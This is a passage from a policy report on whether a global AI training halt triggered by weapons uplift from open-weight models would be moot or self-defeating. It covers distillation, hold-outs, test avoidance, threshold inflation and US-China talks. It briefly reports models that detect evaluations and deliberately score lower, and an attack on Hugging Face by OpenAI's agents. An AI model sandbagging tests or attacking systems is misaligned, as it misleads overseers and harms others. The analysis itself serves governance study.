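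There is also good evidence that open-weight developers could keep going. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that data copied from other models mainly gives a model a useful start, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1 work showed that a model could learn to reason this way without starting from copied reasoning, though less efficiently. Zyphra distils other companies' models itself, so the author knows the technique well but also has an interest in defending it.

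Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees that distillation is becoming less important. It is most useful when a developer enters a new field in which American models are far ahead. He also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. If so, a halt would hurt open-weight developers less than it appears to, because the older models they could still distill might teach nearly as well as new ones. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that distillation clearly gives Chinese companies a boost, but that several other factors are at least as important.

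America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a cycle of copying explains a constant lag of a few months better than independent invention does. The lag is weak evidence of copying, because two groups that improve at the same pace for separate reasons also stay a constant distance apart. Knowledge also moves in both directions, and the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that closed developers frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models.

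Recent restrictions may provide a better test. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the gap could widen to about nine months (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). But American officials tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time as American companies tightened their defences against distillation, so it would be hard to tell which caused the gap to widen.

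Most of these estimates also concern a slightly different situation from a halt. Khan's estimate is of what would happen if Chinese developers lost access to American models that kept improving. In a halt, they could still copy the existing models but would have no better ones to copy. *America First* suggests that the United States might be able to slow progress worldwide by itself, but calls the idea speculation. The essay asks for a measurement of how much of each foreign release derives from American models, which nobody appears to have made.

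The evidence is even weaker for weapons uplift. The campaigns Anthropic described targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, not biology. Models probably learn much of their biology from scientific text, which would remain available during a halt. But open-weight models are furthest behind on long tasks that require tools, and skill at those tasks may be what lets a model turn knowledge into sustained help. A halt would therefore probably do more to slow their progress at guiding a project than at answering questions about pathogens.

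### A crossed threshold as a warning

The fourth premise is reasonable, since a harm is no reason for a halt that does nothing about it. But people can also respond to a harm they cannot undo because it helps them anticipate the next one. Regulators ground a type of aircraft after a crash, although this cannot save anyone who was on board. Negotiators could likewise treat a crossed threshold as a warning that capabilities are advancing quickly and that developers have poor control over where they end up. *America First* reports that many people took the attack on Hugging Face in this way. Applying the same reasoning to weapons uplift is this report's reconstruction.

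The discovery that open-weight models have crossed the threshold is a much better argument for a halt if nobody had tested for it than if everyone expected it, because an unnoticed crossing would be more surprising if developers' controls were good. Suppose negotiators initially think good and poor controls are equally likely. If open-weight models had a 60% chance of crossing the threshold unnoticed under poor controls and a 10% chance under good ones, discovering that this has happened raises the probability of poor controls from 50% to about 86%. If developers had openly predicted the crossing and decided to publish anyway, it might have been 90% likely under poor controls and 80% likely under good ones, and the probability would rise only to about 53%.

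A warning also has to be about something worse than what has already happened. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay from mid-2025, estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping such models closed and well protected. Most of those expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay puts at somewhat more than 0.1% a year, with about 30 million deaths. Those figures give only a little over 30,000 deaths a year, so the estimate requires a chance nearer 0.3% or some much deadlier outbreaks, and the author calls it quite uncertain. More important for a halt, the essay claims that expected deaths would keep rising after models crossed this threshold, as amateurs succeeded more often and models began to help with research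 into new weapons, which would mean that most of the danger was still to come.

Scott Alexander doubts that anyone needs to act on such a warning. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would alarm governments into acting while the worst was still avoidable. The main objection, which he acknowledges, is that attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt one in the interval. If serious attempts occur once every two years on average and the interval lasts a year, the chance of no attempt is about 61%. Alexander also expects AI to make attacks more frequent, and at two attempts a year the chance falls to about 14%. A trigger based on tests doesn't depend on an attack happening in time, and it can fire before anyone is hurt.

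The warning argument can hurt the credibility of those who make it. Toner suspects that some people who call for keeping dangerous models from terrorists are at least as worried about AI escaping human control, but cite terrorism because it sounds like a more respectable concern. This makes them appear to want a permanent and invasive ban on access. If the parties to a halt value existing uplift mainly as evidence of how fast AI is advancing, they would do better to say so than to promise protection from models that people already have.

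Toner's distinction between fixed-capability and frontier policy targets explains much of the disagreement. A fixed-capability target is a given level of help, such as enough to let a novice make a known pathogen, and it becomes cheaper and easier to reach every year. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any time, which still require enormous computing clusters. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Large clusters of chips may be a bottleneck for frontier training, but there is none for copying a finished model. A training halt targets the frontier, so it is badly suited to a fixed level of uplift that is already public and better suited to capabilities beyond that level.

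### Time for defences to catch up

A halt might also help with uplift already released, by giving defences time to catch up. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in closed models and its spread to everyone. In that period, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. When she wrote, she judged that the world had already entered this period for models that help novices make known pathogens.

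Once open-weight models provide the help, the buffer for that capability is over and a halt cannot reopen it. A halt also doesn't speed up work on defences, but it can stop the threat from growing in the meantime. Suppose a government needs two years to prepare for the uplift available today. Its defences will be two years out of date when they are ready if open-weight models keep improving, but will match the threat they were designed for if all developers stop. Many of these defences would work whether or not attackers had AI. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues that controls on the physical route to a weapon plausibly depend much less on whether models are open.

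Commey's model can give a rough idea of how much extra time is worth. He considers a developer that gives defenders a model before releasing it to everyone. They gain a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute and τ the length of the window in years. His assumptions then give:

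P(head start) = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey does not discuss training halts, but the formula can be applied to one if τ is the length of the halt and λ is the rate at which adversaries get the next level of capability from somewhere else. With λ at 0.95 again, if defenders need a year on average, a one-year halt gives them a 44% chance of finishing first, and a two-year halt gives them 50%. If they need four months on average, a one-year halt gives them a 74% chance. Under these assumptions, speeding up defence improves the odds far more than lengthening the halt. A halt that held back other sources of the capability would also improve the odds, by lowering λ. Defenders have no chance of a head start against uplift that adversaries already have.

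A halt could also slow some defences. Toner wants defenders to use the best available models for work such as monitoring disease, and during a halt they could keep using existing models but would not get better ones.

### Moot, early and informative triggers

Calling the trigger "moot" can obscure the differences between three situations, which the fishing moratorium described earlier illustrates. If the last fish is gone, the moratorium is moot because there is nothing left to protect. If the survey count is already below the agreed number when the fleets sign, the moratorium starts that day and the remaining fish still benefit. If the stock has collapsed in one bay, a moratorium comes too late for that bay, but the collapse is useful evidence about the neighbouring ones.

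A weapons-uplift trigger is moot only if further training would add no danger, or if a halt would not reduce the danger it adds. Current evidence does not show that further training would be harmless. A trigger that is already met when the agreement is signed has a different fault. It does not determine when the halt begins, so the parties could simply write a start date into the agreement. They can still cite the crossed threshold as evidence, but they need to explain what it is evidence of and how a halt would help.

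### Four cases

How much of the mootness argument applies depends on which models have crossed the threshold. The table shows how the argument applies to the three senses of "anchor": the condition that starts the halt, the harm that justifies it, and the point parties can agree on.

| Models above the threshold | Trigger | Justifying harm | Point of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One closed model | Survives | Survives | Survives, if rivals accept the leader's position |
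| One country's open-weight models | Fires on signing | Survives for further uplift only | Survives, but blame weakens it |
| Several countries' open-weight models | Fires on signing | Survives for further uplift only | Survives |
| Several countries' open-weight models, with a more dangerous rung still closed | Survives for the higher rung | Survives for the higher rung | Survives |

When only one closed model exceeds the threshold, the second premise is false, and the first is irrelevant because nobody has released the weights. The developer can still restrict the model, and its weapons uplift is not publicly available. A halt could stop other developers from reaching the same level and publishing the weights a few months later, though it would not prevent misuse of the existing model. The trigger can still anchor a halt in all three senses. The difficulty is political, because a halt would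 leave that developer in the lead and require everyone else to stop behind it.

If one country's developers have published such models, people everywhere can download them, so the existing uplift is as irreversible as if ten countries had published them. But in that case a single government may be able to prevent the next release, so a halt that includes it could greatly limit further uplift. That government may, however, take the justification for the halt as an accusation. In 2026, when American officials complained to Chinese regulators about distillation, the regulators defended it as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Raising weapons uplift could start a similar dispute about who is at fault.

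When several countries' open-weight models exceed the threshold, no party can plausibly put all the blame on another, and none can solve the problem alone. This makes uplift a better basis for agreement, even though it no longer helps the parties choose when to start the halt. Growing uplift can justify the halt, although existing uplift cannot, provided the halt covers or at least slows the developers who would publish the next models. The mootness argument would fully succeed if novices already succeeded about as often as any model could make them, and no worse weapon were within reach. The human trials give no sign that novices have reached that success rate.

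The last case is probably the nearest to the present, if one accepts the companies' precautionary reading of test scores for the lower rung. The more dangerous rung might be help with designing new weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could not yet provide such help at the level of its upper threshold. No one has shown that any of the irreversibly released models has that capability, so a halt could still keep it from becoming public. Weapons uplift can still anchor a halt in all three senses if the parties tie the trigger to the higher rung. The crossing of the lower rung is evidence of how quickly a capability can pass from closed models to open ones.

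## The argument that the trigger defeats itself

A trigger defeats itself if it makes its own purpose harder to achieve. A halt tied to weapons uplift would do this if it left would-be attackers with more help than they would otherwise have had, or made their activity harder to notice. The parties would then be better off not signing. This is a more serious charge than saying that the trigger is moot and the halt would achieve little, and it needs more evidence. Only fragments of the argument are in print, from which one can reconstruct five ways the trigger could defeat itself: a hold-out keeps releasing models, developers publish weights to avoid a halt, users leave monitored models, developers avoid incriminating tests, and negotiators raise the threshold until it binds nobody. Some of these problems would affect any halt, while others would disappear if the parties chose a different trigger.

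### A hold-out keeps releasing

Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one good supplier. If C₁ to Cₙ are the capabilities of the models that n developers offer, the help that person can get depends on the best of them:

available capability = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

Suppose three developers publish models that score 100, 98 and 97 points on some index, and each gains 15 points a year. If the first two stop and the third continues, the third passes 100 after a fifth of a year (3 ÷ 15), or about 73 days. The table shows the best available model if the third developer keeps its pace, slows down or speeds up.

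| | At the start | After 73 days | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | 100 | 103 | 115 |
| Two stop, the third gains 15 points a year | 100 | 100 | 112 |
| Two stop, the third gains 7.5 points a year | 100 | 100 | 104.5 |
| Two stop, the third gains 20 points a year | 100 | 101 | 117 |

If the third developer keeps its pace, the other two give up a year of progress to reduce the available capability by three points. That is a small benefit for what they gave up, but misusers still have slightly less help than they would have without the halt. The halt backfires within the year only if the third developer gains more than 18 points, because its model would then pass the 115 points that the leader would have reached without the halt. Customers, investors and researchers who left the halted companies might speed it up that much, but a developer that learns by copying the leaders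 would probably slow down.

The result also depends on who stops. If the first two models are closed and their safeguards work, a misuser could get real help only from the third model. That model goes from 97 to 112 in a year whether or not the others stop, so the halt neither reduces nor increases the help available to a misuser unless it changes the third developer's pace.

Many developers could hold out against a halt. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of Chinese AI as a threat to American security, counted at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight models. Competitors have also carried on during Anthropic's delay in training its next model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared in early December alongside news that MiniMax had launched a new flagship model and Alibaba had released a smaller open one.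 Both companies had presumably trained these models before they heard of Anthropic's delay, so the launches aren't evidence that the delay made anyone hurry.

The best reply is that the parties should bring the third developer into the agreement, or slow it by restricting its access to chips and better models. If they can do neither, that developer would be a problem for any halt, whether it is triggered by weapons uplift, computing power or a calendar date.

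### Publishing weights to avoid a halt

A marginal trigger fires when the best new model is too far ahead of the best open-weight one. A developer can therefore avoid a halt by improving the open-weight models. Suppose its closed model scores 160, the best open-weight model scores 155, and the trigger is a lead of 8 points. The developer expects its next model to score 165, a lead of 10. If it first publishes the weights of its 160-point model, the lead will be only 5 and it can continue training. Everyone else would then have permanent access to a model 5 points better than the previous best open-weight one. The trigger would fully defeat itself, because the agreement would have rewarded a developer for spreading the capability that worried the parties.

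This could happen only if the baseline moved with each release and the agreement left the parties free to publish. The developer would also have to value further training more than the income from its older model, which would shrink anyway once the new one came out. The release could do further damage by helping hold-outs. Many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Meta's open-weight Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

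Nobody has signed an agreement with a marginal trigger, so no developer can yet have published a model to avoid one. Companies and analysts give other reasons for open releases. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) argued that open models were essential to American technological leadership, economic growth and national security. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) attributes Chinese openness to the trust and worldwide adoption it has won, despite some lost revenue. Releases made for these reasons would raise the baseline even if no developer was trying to avoid a halt.

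Some AI companies have recently shown restraint, however. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. The Chinese government had just proposed to ban exports of AI tools for attacking important infrastructure, which may explain this restraint better than any general reluctance to publish. The restraint also concerned hacking rather than biology, although Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, warned that models would soon have enough biological ability to do harm too.

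DeepSeek has written a comparison with other developers' models into its own release rules. In December 2026 it began sorting models into three levels, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes the levels:

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
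|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passing the applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis against red lines, strict mitigation and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and documented evidence that the remaining risk is well below the red lines |

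A competitor's release can change the level of a DeepSeek model. If DeepSeek's model scores 157 in biology and the best open-weight model scores 155, DeepSeek's model is at L2. If Moonshot AI then releases an open-weight model that scores 158, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. But DeepSeek applies more scrutiny to a release that would raise the baseline, whereas a marginal trigger could reward such a release. DeepSeek determines how strict that scrutiny is, because the committee consists of its own managers and staff, with outside experts invited when necessary.

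Freezing the baseline removes this incentive completely, because later releases can't change a frozen baseline. The parties could instead keep a moving baseline that excludes their own releases, but a friendly developer outside the agreement could still publish a model for them. This problem therefore gives the parties a reason to reject a marginal trigger with a moving baseline, but not to reject a halt or a capability trigger in general.

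### Users leaving monitored models

A halt could make misuse harder to detect even if it made no one more capable. If closed models stop improving while open-weight ones keep improving, some users will switch to models they can run privately. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic was able to spot the scientists it blocked over possible weapons work partly because it runs Claude itself.

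Suppose that 60 people seek help with a weapon from closed models, and that the developers catch a third of them, or 20. If half of the 60 move to open-weight models on their own machines, the developers catch only 10 at the same rate, although the number of misusers hasn't changed. The people who moved may get less capable help, since open-weight models are still somewhat behind closed ones, so the overall danger could rise or fall.

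This assumes that monitoring would have caught some of the people who move. A careful group already has good reason to avoid closed models. Careless users are probably less likely to succeed with a weapon, but they are the easiest to catch, and a halt could move some of them away from monitored models.

At least one switch to an open-weight model is well documented, though a defender made it. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents, it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The closed models' safeguards had wrongly flagged the investigation as an attempted attack. Because refusals caused this switch, it is better evidence about the side effects of strict filters than about a halt.

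Attackers use open-weight models too. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. It is unclear whether those hackers would otherwise have used a closed model. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) argues more generally that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on developers. These models have grown more popular without a coordinated halt, and nobody has measured how many more users a halt would drive to them.

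A training halt would leave existing closed models in service, so users would have no immediate reason to leave them. If open-weight developers also stopped training, the gap between open and closed models would stay about the same, and the halt would give users little reason to switch later. The risk of users moving to open-weight models is greatest when a halt covers only closed developers, whatever the trigger.

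### Avoiding or hiding a positive result

A capability trigger makes bad news expensive for the people best placed to discover it. Let c be the cost of a test, p the probability that it fires the trigger, and L the cost of the halt to the developer. If nothing happens to a developer that never tests, skipping the test costs nothing, whereas the expected cost of running it is:

cost of testing = c + pL

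If a test has a 20% chance of firing the trigger and the halt would cost the developer $5 billion, running the test carries an expected loss of $1 billion, plus the cost of the test itself. The developer might still test for safety or for its reputation, but the agreement would give it a strong reason not to.

The parties can largely reverse this incentive by treating a missing test as a positive result. Skipping the test then costs the full L, so testing is cheaper whenever c is less than (1 − p)L, which is $4 billion in the example. A developer almost certain to fire the trigger might still skip the test, but it would have to stop anyway.

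Preventing a developer from running a weak test is harder. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less only during them, as American regulators revealed in 2015. AI developers could similarly lower a model's score by giving it poor tools or too little time. Scores may also be too low even when the developer is honest. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee TC260, cites industry reports of models that detected a test and deliberately did worse on it.

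SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, about 31 models, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), an article on a Bulgarian news site. This shows that publication is rare, but not that developers hide results to avoid a halt. A company may test a model and keep the results private, and none of these companies faced an agreement that would have made it stop.

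DeepSeek has recently allowed unusually independent testing. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia AI alone chose the tests, ran them and drew the conclusions. The fee was fixed beforehand and did not depend on the findings. This is good evidence that a leading open-weight developer will accept outside scrutiny when a bad result has limited consequences. It is much weaker evidence that DeepSeek would be as open if the result could stop its training.

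Governments could have the same incentive as companies. A state that expected its developers to set off the trigger might fund fewer tests or classify the results, although no state is known to have done so for this reason. Foreign or international evaluators would be a better safeguard than evaluators chosen by the state, but they would need access to models before release, which is much more intrusive than downloading published weights.

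Hidden results weaken every trigger that relies on measured capability, so a trigger based on hacking or self-improvement would have the same problem as one based on weapons uplift. A halt that started on a fixed date would avoid it. A limit on computing power would be vulnerable to hidden computing instead, which may be easier to manage because large clusters need many chips and a lot of electricity.

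### Raising the threshold until it binds nobody

If developers have already met the threshold, signing the agreement means stopping immediately. A threshold of 95 points would stop all three developers if their models were at 100, 98 and 97. Any of them could offer to sign if the threshold were a little higher, and only a threshold above 100 would let all three continue. If negotiations took a year, the leader would be at 115, and the negotiators would have to raise the threshold again to let everyone continue. They could justify each increase on respectable technical grounds, such as doubts about a test, and end up with an agreement that requires nothing of any developer.

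Negotiators can also choose a threshold that binds only the other side. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. As an example of specific performance thresholds, he gives the Missile Technology Control Regime, which uses a missile's range and payload. He argues that people do not yet understand AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. An uplift test would give negotiators more to argue over than a missile's range, because they could change the participants, the baseline or the scoring without changing the threshold itself.

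Governments have settled for generous limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, which allowed most of their testing to continue. The treaty was weak, but it did rule out the largest explosions.

No government is known to have negotiated over a weapons-uplift trigger, but companies have loosened their own promises. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached red lines. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute has campaigned for a pause and is not a neutral judge, though the changes to Anthropic's policy described earlier support its complaint. Some of the companies made their pledges conditional on competitors' conduct, an excuse that a coordinated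 halt would weaken. The record therefore shows that companies easily loosen promises they make alone, but it is weaker evidence about promises that several parties make to one another.

A threshold that binds nobody when the agreement is signed can still be useful. If the leader scores 100 and gains 15 points a year, a threshold of 115 gives the parties a year to prepare their tests before the halt begins. The threshold becomes meaningless only if the parties keep raising it, and they could make that difficult by requiring unanimous consent. The pressure to raise it is greatest for a trigger based on help that open-weight models already give, because every party would have to stop at once. Other capability triggers face the same pressure as models approach them. Negotiators could also postpone a fixed start date, but everyone would see the delay.

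### Which governments would have to take part

Most of the open-weight models in Reflection's comparison came from American and Chinese companies, so a halt that either country did not join would leave a strong hold-out. Developers in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also publish weights. Their governments joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, but it did not commit anyone to stop training. None of the three appears to have taken a public position on a halt tied to weapons uplift.

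The United States favours open models and opposes international restrictions. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish open models but left the decision to them. A year later, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models also help defenders. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, President Trump asked for care with what he called "super intelligence", but added, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). That position is hard to reconcile with a treaty to stop training, though it leaves room for narrower cooperation.

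China's position is less settled. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Many people took the call for open source as a commitment to keep publishing weights, but Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Xi has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*), which would make a general retreat from open models diplomatically awkward.

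China's official safety framework contains the same tension. It gives development and security equal weight but calls innovation the first priority. It warns that users can remove or bypass the safeguards of open models, and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. It also calls for research on shared principles for handling catastrophic AI risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025) observed that the previous version, from 2025, already covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng described version 3.0 as a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. The framework is non-binding guidance, so it could help negotiators find common language but could not enforce a halt.

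Export controls would give Beijing a more direct way to limit open releases. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The draft criteria for large models include training with 10²⁶ computing operations, having at least two trillion parameters, or ranking in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. A model that others overtook could stop meeting the ranking criterion without becoming any less dangerous.

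The draft leaves most online AI services alone, and the ministries took comments on it until November 15. ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear exactly what counts as exporting a model, though exporters had to register the listed technologies immediately. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* argues that Beijing is not stopping open releases now but is showing that it can. The controls could reduce the supply of new Chinese weights, but they would not stop Chinese companies from training stronger models at home.

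### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade before the two presidents met in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The governments then agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 10 or shortly before, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the dialogue had begun. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The two governments were also setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

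Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's Xinhua news agency reported that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. None of these accounts mentions a training halt or a weapons-uplift trigger.

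Shared testing practices would make results harder to dispute and could eventually make them harder to hide. But exchanging methods does not let foreign evaluators test an unreleased model, and a warning channel does not oblige either side to stop anything. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting advanced chip sales to China. That could slow a Chinese hold-out, but it might also make Beijing suspect that a halt was meant to preserve the American lead.

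Goldsmith (2026), in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that the two countries have a common interest in limiting biological risks from open models because those risks cross borders. He proposes intelligence work to detect biological threats, some of it shared, and common standards for screening laboratories that might produce dangerous agents. Lewis, writing before the dialogue began, was more pessimistic. He thought that China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously and that Beijing believed it could manage them without a pause. The dialogue has since partly resolved his first doubt, at least for China, but neither government has yet offered to stop training if the other does.

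## Setting the trigger at the next increment of uplift

Governments could discuss a halt without first agreeing on how dangerous existing open-weight models are. They could take the uplift already publicly available as the baseline and promise to stop training before AI models exceed it by a defined amount. No government or company appears to have published such a proposal for weapons uplift, but company policies, trial designs and criticisms of them contain most of the elements.

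A test can show that a model has taken the step only after somebody has trained it. To halt before then, the parties must either draw the line some way short of the help they fear or act on a forecast. Anthropic's policy already allows forecasts for AI that speeds up AI research, where the threshold applies if the company would "observe or expect" a given acceleration. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic declared this threshold met in November 2026, a day after it released Claude Mythos 5.2, because of models it expected to build.

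### The next rung

The most obvious next step is from help with known weapons to help with novel ones, or from help for novices to help for experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have already defined higher thresholds of this kind, and neither appears to have announced that a model has reached one in biology or chemistry.

Anthropic has become less certain over time that its models fall below the upper threshold. In June 2026 it called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 was only modestly more capable and still below the threshold, and in November it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's biology ratings have stayed at High, and the company presented its April tests of GPT-5.5 as ruling out Critical, according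 to Anterola and colleagues. But OpenAI has not said in its published evaluations what result would count as Critical, and Google DeepMind has not published an upper threshold for these weapons.

The tests behind the Mythos 5.1 decision show how hard it is to find the line. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a 3 on the scale, and a third gave it 0. A halt set to trigger at 3 would begin if the rule used the chemists' median, but not if it used their mean, which was 2.

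A second exercise tested more directly whether a model can replace scarce experts. Five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant-disease teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The evaluators concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold, because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. That may be right, and five teams are too few to prove otherwise, but a government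 that distrusted Anthropic could draw the opposite conclusion from the same results.

Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up again from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, although no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi agreed that the model had not reached the upper threshold but complained that Anthropic had not said what higher number would have changed its mind. A company may manage without such a number, but treaty parties would have to agree on one before seeing the results.

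They would also have to fix the trigger's wording. In April 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold covered significant help to groups, such as expert-backed teams, seeking weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues report that the company conceded at the time that this wording, taken "at face value", described Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already", though it thought such a literal reading missed the risk it cared about. A halt tied to that wording might have begun at once. Under the stricter wording that Anthropic adopted in May, which requires a model to replace rare experts, a halt would still not have begun after three more Mythos models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change among its policy revisions. Reviewing that document in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi worries that the new wording covers only one route to a novel weapon, and expects any leading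 developer to amend a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed.

### Levels between the rungs

Some critics of the companies' thresholds want intermediate warning levels, each tied to a particular bottleneck that a model removes. They argue that the current levels make it too easy to conclude that nothing has changed. An evaluator can show that a model falls below the upper threshold by pointing to one stage where its help is weak, but showing that it has reached the threshold requires evidence that it can help all the way from design to use, which nobody can ethically test. Anthropic gave this argument some support when it placed Mythos 5.1 below the upper threshold but still restricted access to its research biology abilities.

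Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing an agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. Information is the main barrier to planning, while hands-on skill or physical access matters more at most of the other stages. Existing tests mostly cover planning and parts of enhancement, and evaluators have no agreed way to test preparation or delivery.

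Intermediate levels might catch uplift that barely changes the rate of completed attacks. Suppose an attack has five stages that must all succeed, and a novice has a 60% chance at each of the first four but only a 5% chance at the last. The novice's overall chance is 0.6⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.65%. A model that raised the first four stages to 80% would bring the total to only about 2%, and even a large trial might miss the change. If a later tool then raised the last stage to 50%, the total would jump to about 20%, compared with 6.5% without the earlier model's help. A trigger that counted completed attempts would not fire until the last stage improved, whereas intermediate levels would have fired when the earlier model improved the first four.

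Some of those bottlenecks may already be weakening. Anterola and colleagues point to laboratory automation and specialised design tools, which could turn physical problems into information problems that AI handles better. They also warn that some stages have more than one route. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, someone who can try both has a 19% chance, so a trial of only one route would understate the danger.

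Evaluators could define an intermediate level by measures such as how long a task takes or how often a specialist has to correct the work. The main drawback is that this could raise a false alarm when a model removes one bottleneck but another still stops the attacker. It would make more sense for the first removal to trigger compulsory testing of the remaining stages, and for the second or third to trigger the halt. The parties would need to agree on the list of stages and the order of responses in advance, because a developer whose model had just removed a bottleneck would have a strong incentive to call it unimportant.

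### A cumulative allowance

The third way is to define the step as a total above a frozen baseline. As with a carbon budget, the parties allow a fixed amount of extra uplift, shared by all developers for as long as the agreement lasts. A model that adds a little uplift over its predecessor uses up part of the allowance, which does not reset with the next release.

Anthropic's releases in the second half of 2026 show why the parties might want this. The company found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5, and thezvi called the Mythos 5.2 results "a modest improvement all around". Both findings may have been correct. But the system card Anthropic publishes with each model discusses how that model changes the company's most recent overall risk assessment, which makes the gradual build-up described earlier easy to miss.

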